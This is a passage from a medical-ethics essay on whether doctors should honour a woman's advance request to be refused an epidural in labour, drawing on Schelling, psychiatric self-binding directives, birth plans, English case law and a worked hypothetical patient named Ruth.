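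Caliendo and Findley compare the two standards using a fruit tree. Suppose a fruit is worth 1 if its owner eats it unripe today and 2 if she waits until tomorrow, and she multiplies any future value by 0.4. Today, waiting is worth only 0.8 to her, so she eats the fruit unripe. If the tree bears a single fruit, a commitment to wait benefits the self who planted the tree and the self who eats the ripe fruit, but the self who has to wait gets 0.8 instead of 1.

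Now suppose the tree bears a second fruit the next day. Without a commitment, the first day's self eats one unripe fruit and expects to eat another the next day, worth 1.4 to her in total. With a commitment, she eats nothing that day but expects two ripe fruits, worth 1.6. She now prefers the commitment because it also binds the next day's self, and the later selves prefer it too.

The woman before labour gains from the commitment, and the woman after it probably does, but the woman in labour loses. As with the tree that bears one fruit, she gets no benefit in return from anyone else's restraint. Dividing the labour into hours doesn't help, because a single epidural ends the drug-free birth and restraint in later hours can't restore it. By the first self's preferences, the doctor should withhold the drug. The Pareto criterion doesn't rank the two choices, because withholding the drug would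 leave the woman in labour worse off and giving it would leave the other two selves worse off.

### What the doctor should do

A doctor who accepted Elster's test, or followed the first self's preferences, would withhold the drug and listen only for signs of some other trouble. A doctor who relied on later endorsement would need good reason to expect that this woman won't blame the doctor for refusing, which is hard to predict for a first birth.

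On den Hartogh's view, the doctor should first ask what has changed. If the woman mentions nothing she hadn't foreseen, the doctor can remind her what she decided and why. If she mentions something new that would have altered her decision, the earlier request no longer prevents the doctor from giving her anaesthesia. Dworkin's ranking and Dougherty's rule both favour the present request if she is in a fit state to make it, and *The Ulysses contract in obstetrics* requires only that her choice be clear.

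It seems right to give most women the drug. The arguments for the earlier request show at best that asking for the drug during labour is a mistake she warned the doctor about. When her life isn't in danger, that is a weak reason to leave her in severe pain, especially as none of the people who feel sure it is a mistake are in pain themselves.

The answer is less clear for a woman whose doctor refused her anaesthesia in an earlier labour, who was glad of it, and who asks for the same again. She has been through both the pain and the refusal, so it is harder to say that she didn't know what she was asking for. A doctor might reasonably keep refusing for longer, but would still have to consider whether this labour was different from the last.

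## What clinical ethics and law do with such instructions

A doctor who wanted to keep refusing the woman anaesthesia would get little help from contract law. In his 1982 lecture, Schelling observed that courts enforce promises people make to each other but not promises they make to themselves. A smoker who promises himself never to smoke again can release himself whenever he wants a cigarette. A church may support such a promise, which Schelling called a vow, using a term from the legal scholar Charles Fried.

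A doctor can promise the woman in labour to refuse her anaesthesia, but she releases the doctor from that promise when she asks for the drug. Schelling described a similar problem at weight-loss farms. The managers can agree to forgo their fee if a guest leaves early, but they can't hold him when he asks to go, and he can't sue them afterwards for letting him out. The guest could bind himself by joining the army, because the army has its own interest in keeping recruits. An obstetrician has no comparable interest in a patient going without an epidural.

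Schelling thought people might reasonably want the law to help them bind themselves, but he did not go so far as to recommend it. The objection that appealed to him most was that people could be coerced into binding themselves. A Los Angeles judge had offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare fraud on condition that she let doctors sterilise her. Schelling expected employers, parole boards and spouses to start demanding vows once courts would enforce them. A binding refusal of anaesthesia would invite the same pressure, for example from a husband with strong views about natural birth.

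Schelling also worried about emergencies. A man who asked the authorities to revoke his driving licence might one day need to drive, so they would need a procedure for making an exception that he couldn't use merely because he felt like driving. For a woman in labour, someone would have to carry out that procedure within minutes.

### Binding oneself to psychiatric treatment

An ordinary advance directive contains instructions for a time when the patient has lost decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a medical choice. Gloeckler, Scholten and colleagues (2025) compared eleven jurisdictions in *An International Comparison of Psychiatric Advance Directive Policy* and found that in all of them a general medical directive takes effect only after that loss. By then the patient is often unconscious and has no present wish that could conflict with the document.

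In psychiatry, a Ulysses contract, which specialists call a self-binding directive, is for a patient who will be awake and objecting. While he is well, he consents to hospital admission and treatment during a future episode of illness and tells staff to go ahead even if he refuses. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* adds that he cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances for which he wrote it.

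Gloeckler and colleagues give the example of a man with bipolar disorder who knows that lithium works for him and that he tends to refuse all medication when manic. He may want staff to admit him before he becomes dangerous, which is earlier than the law otherwise allows. Matthé Scholten, one of the researchers, said in a news release from Ruhr-Universität Bochum that patients often do social and financial damage before their health is at serious risk, and regret it afterwards.

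In a case published in 1982 and retold in Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014), a patient called J.S. consented to take part in research on an experimental drug but later refused. The research unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent did not override his refusal, and staff withdrew him. Once he was back on his usual medication, he begged for another chance.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser published *Ulysses and the Psychiatrists*, a long analysis of such contracts, in the same year. Schelling concluded from it that what seems best for these patients could conflict with much wider constitutional principles, such as the ban on involuntary servitude. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023), a review of 50 articles, lists two objections found only in Dresser's work. The first is that psychiatrists can't accurately predict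 how an episode will escalate, so they may admit people unnecessarily. The second is that enforcing the contract on a patient who resists takes physical force, backed by the state.

The best reply to Dresser is that many of these patients end up in hospital against their will anyway, later and in worse condition. Several legislatures have since given psychiatric directives some legal force, though most of them don't let patients bind themselves.

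| Jurisdiction | What a psychiatric directive can do | How the patient can revoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Binds the patient to treatment he consented to in advance | In writing |
| Washington State | Binds the patient to treatment he consented to in advance | He decides beforehand whether he can revoke it after losing capacity |
| Virginia | Permits treatment over his later objection, if he has lost capacity and a clinician certified that he understood this when he signed | In writing, by a clear spoken statement or by destroying it |
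| Germany | Binds doctors to his refusals, even during a compulsory hospital stay | No formalities |
| England and Wales | Covers refusals of electroconvulsive therapy and of some treatment in the community | No formalities |
| Victoria, Australia | Guides doctors without binding them | In a signed, dated and witnessed document |

The Dutch have had legal provisions for self-binding directives since 2008 and updated them in 2020 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, 2023). An independent expert must certify that the patient has capacity when signing the document, which must say when it takes effect and how long compulsory care may last. Stephenson and colleagues report complaints that legal authorisation took so long that the directives were useless in a crisis. Most labours are shorter than most psychiatric crises, so an obstetric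 version would have to work much faster.

Patients with bipolar disorder seem to favour self-binding directives. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey that a British charity emailed to about 20,000 people. Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77 per cent thought it a good idea for a person's care plan to stand even if the person disagreed with it during an episode. Among the 565 who gave clear reasons, 82 per cent were in favour, and nearly nine in ten of these supporters said that illness distorts their thinking. True support may well be lower, however, because only about 6 per cent of the people contacted completed a questionnaire, and the question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea.

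Of the 65 who gave reasons for rejecting the idea, 26 said that their thinking when unwell could still be valid. A woman in labour could say the same with better reason, since wanting relief from severe pain isn't a symptom of distorted thinking. Most respondents had also been in hospital for their illness at least once, so they could draw on past experience that a woman having her first baby doesn't have.

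Most also seemed to assume that staff would overrule them only after they had lost capacity. Stephenson and colleagues call a directive capacity-sensitive if it works this way, and capacity-insensitive if it also overrides the refusals of a competent patient. They recommend trying out only capacity-sensitive directives. Critics say a contract that stops a competent person from changing his mind is like selling oneself into slavery, which John Stuart Mill thought no contract could make binding. Unless labour takes away her capacity, Schelling's woman is asking for a capacity-insensitive directive.

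Standing and Lawlor argue in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* that competence comes in degrees, so a patient may be competent enough to refuse treatment and still be less competent than when he signed the contract. This might support the woman's earlier request. They have in mind people with severe episodic illness who have relapsed before, but pain and exhaustion could also reduce competence. If the more competent decision always prevailed, though, a patient who turned down an operation when rested could never accept it when tired.

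### Birth plans

Obstetricians don't usually hold a woman to her birth plan. In Privia's *Birth Goals* (2024), a form for American patients, the doctor states that the plan is not a contract and that he or she will offer whatever might help "despite this document". Family Health Centers' *Birth Plan Instructions* (2020), from Louisville, remind the woman that she can change her mind during labour.

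Paul Burcher of Albany Medical College gives birth plans more weight in *The Ulysses contract in obstetrics*, though not enough to override a woman's clear choices in labour. Schelling's woman makes a clear choice, so on Burcher's view her plan would not bind her at the very time she meant it to. The plan could still protect her when her choice isn't clear, for instance if she is too absorbed in a contraction to answer and her mother wants to order an epidural. But then it restrains other people on her behalf, as an ordinary advance directive does.

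Burcher accepts that labour reduces a woman's ability to decide. One can deny this and still favour granting her request for anaesthesia during labour. Pain gives her a strong new reason to want relief, and competent people change their decisions when they have new reasons. On this view, a birth plan is meant to limit what the doctor does, without restricting her later choices. Even if she and the doctor had signed a real contract, they could dissolve it by agreement, and a doctor who cares about consent should agree.

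The strongest objection comes from the woman who did intend to limit her own choices. She may ask for a birth plan that does this, but the doctor need not provide it. This answers her better than saying that birth plans have a different purpose, because she is asking for one with this purpose.

*Ethics round table* (Wilkinson, Teli and colleagues, 2025) discusses two hypothetical patients from the viewpoints of service users, midwives, obstetricians and philosophers. Felicity, who is 44 and expecting her first baby, wants minimal intervention and no epidural. Rosa, whose last birth ended in an emergency caesarean, says she would not permit forceps or another caesarean under any circumstances. The contributors agree that staff must respect both women's refusals, but the obstetricians, Brenda Kelly and Lawrence Impey, would raise any advance refusal with Rosa again if an emergency arose at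 home.

The philosophers in the group, Rebecca Brown and Elselijn Kingma, recommend draft Dutch guidance for women who want care outside medical guidelines. Under this guidance, staff should tell a woman that she can always change her mind, and should check at intervals whether her plan needs changing, without nagging her. This suits Felicity as described. But if she had also asked staff to refuse her an epidural later, each check would remind her that she could have the epidural she was trying to avoid.

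Some women are refused anaesthesia without having asked to be. Vice reported that a woman named Murphy had written on her birth plan that she would ask for an epidural if she wanted one. She asked repeatedly and never got it. Months later, she learned that staff had expected her to deliver before it took effect. More than a year after the birth, she still cried when she spoke about it. Her reaction suggests what could happen if a doctor wrongly believed that a patient wanted to be refused, though it doesn't tell us how Schelling's woman would feel.

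### The law in England and Wales

In England and Wales, staff must assume that a woman has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. *Medical authority and expectations of conformity* (Nelson, 2025) quotes the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Re MB* (1997) that a competent woman may decline medical intervention "for rational or irrational reasons or for no reason at all", even if she or her baby may die as a result.

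A refusal made in advance has no force while the woman still has capacity, and she can withdraw it without paperwork by saying in labour that she wants an epidural. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, tells staff to comply when a woman in labour asks for one. Her earlier request therefore gives the doctor no legal ground for refusing.

Pain does not by itself remove a patient's capacity to decide. The patient in *Re MB* had agreed to a caesarean but panicked at the needle when staff tried to give her the anaesthetic. The judges held that her fear had temporarily taken away her capacity, so the doctors could go ahead. They accepted that pain, fatigue or drugs could also do this, but only if the patient was left unable to decide.

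If a woman in labour lost capacity, her advance refusal could take effect, and an anaesthetist who ignored it might be acting unlawfully. This is odd, because the law would hold her to her earlier request only if she lacked the capacity to make her present one. Even then, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an advance refusal is invalid if the person has done anything clearly inconsistent with it remaining her fixed decision, and a lawyer could argue that begging for the drug qualifies. Without a valid refusal, staff would have to act in her best interests. If the dispute went to court, a judge would first decide whether she had capacity and, if she didn't, what was in her best interests.

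Nelson argues that doctors and judges tend to doubt a pregnant woman's capacity when she goes against medical advice. A woman known as GH, who had agoraphobia, at first agreed to go to hospital if her labour required it. Doctors questioned her capacity only after she decided to stay at home. This is some evidence for Nelson's view, but doctors have little reason to test the capacity of a patient who agrees with them, and GH's condition may have changed between the two decisions.

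Nelson's concern also applies to epidurals, because some staff discourage them. She cites a 2020 government inquiry which found that some women had not received epidurals they should have had under the NICE guidelines. Staff who disapprove of epidurals could easily treat a birth plan that refuses one as evidence that the woman now asking for it isn't in her right mind.

### Withholding relief and imposing treatment

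Wilkinson and colleagues describe a standard view in medical ethics that patients have an absolute right to refuse treatment but no right to demand it. A psychiatric Ulysses contract conflicts with the right to refuse. Schelling's woman wants the doctor to turn down a later request for treatment, which looks like a smaller thing to ask.

A doctor can withhold an epidural without touching the woman, so Dresser's objection about force doesn't apply, and one might expect the law to be more willing to enforce an instruction like hers than a psychiatric one. If she had instead asked to be given an epidural even if she refused it in labour, the anaesthetist would have to put a needle in her back while she told him to stop and other people held her still, which would be an assault if she had capacity.

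A psychiatrist who enforces a Ulysses contract gives treatment that he thinks the patient needs, whereas an obstetrician who enforces the woman's instruction withholds treatment. Doctors normally turn down requests because the treatment would be useless, unsafe or too scarce. If an epidural is safe for her and an anaesthetist is free, the doctor's only reason to refuse is what she said earlier. A woman in advanced labour cannot easily go elsewhere, so she may have almost no way around one doctor's refusal.

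### From the clinic to the delivery room

Ruth, a hypothetical patient in England, is 34 weeks pregnant with her second child. She tells her obstetrician that she wants no epidural this time and asks the doctor to refuse her one even if she begs.

The doctor can first follow the steps in the Dutch guidance, starting by asking Ruth why she wants to be refused an epidural. Ruth says that in her last labour she asked for one during the worst half hour and found out afterwards that she had been close to delivering. The doctor explains the benefits and risks of epidurals, corrects any misunderstandings, and tells her she can always change her mind. The doctor then records her wishes and reasons and shares them with the team.

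The remaining measures are suggestions. Ruth and her doctor agree that if she asks for an epidural, the midwife will offer to examine her and tell her how far labour has progressed. Her husband will read out a note Ruth has written to herself. The man with bipolar disorder whom Gloeckler and colleagues describe similarly expects to be more willing to take his medication if someone he loves reasons with him in his own words. The midwife will then offer a warm bath or nitrous oxide, and they will wait twenty minutes.

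They also choose a code word, "harbour". If Ruth pleads for the epidural without saying the word, she wants encouragement first. If she says "harbour", she wants the epidural and no more persuasion. The doctor also asks about emergencies, and Ruth confirms that she wants anaesthesia if she needs a caesarean.

Ruth goes into labour at 40 weeks and asks for an epidural at one in the morning. The midwife calls the anaesthetist straight away, so that the twenty minutes pass while he is on his way. She examines Ruth and tells her she is five centimetres dilated. Ruth's husband reads her the note. Ruth gets into the bath, feels better and says she'll carry on without the epidural.

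At four Ruth is begging for the epidural. When the midwife asks about the code word, Ruth says she doesn't care about the word, she wants the epidural. The midwife should accept this, because the word was meant to help staff tell a complaint from a request, and Ruth has made it plain that this is a request. She also doesn't have to wait another twenty minutes, because she agreed to the delay in case she was wavering, and she no longer is.

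If the midwife has a real reason to doubt Ruth's capacity, she can check it between contractions. She asks what an epidural does, what Ruth would be giving up and whether she still wants it. Ruth says she'll probably be annoyed with herself on Thursday and wants it anyway. The anaesthetist goes over the risks, Ruth consents, and she has the epidural by five.

If the four o'clock examination had shown that the baby would probably arrive before the drug worked, the midwife should have told Ruth and let her decide whether to try it. Murphy's staff made that judgment for her, and she found out months later.
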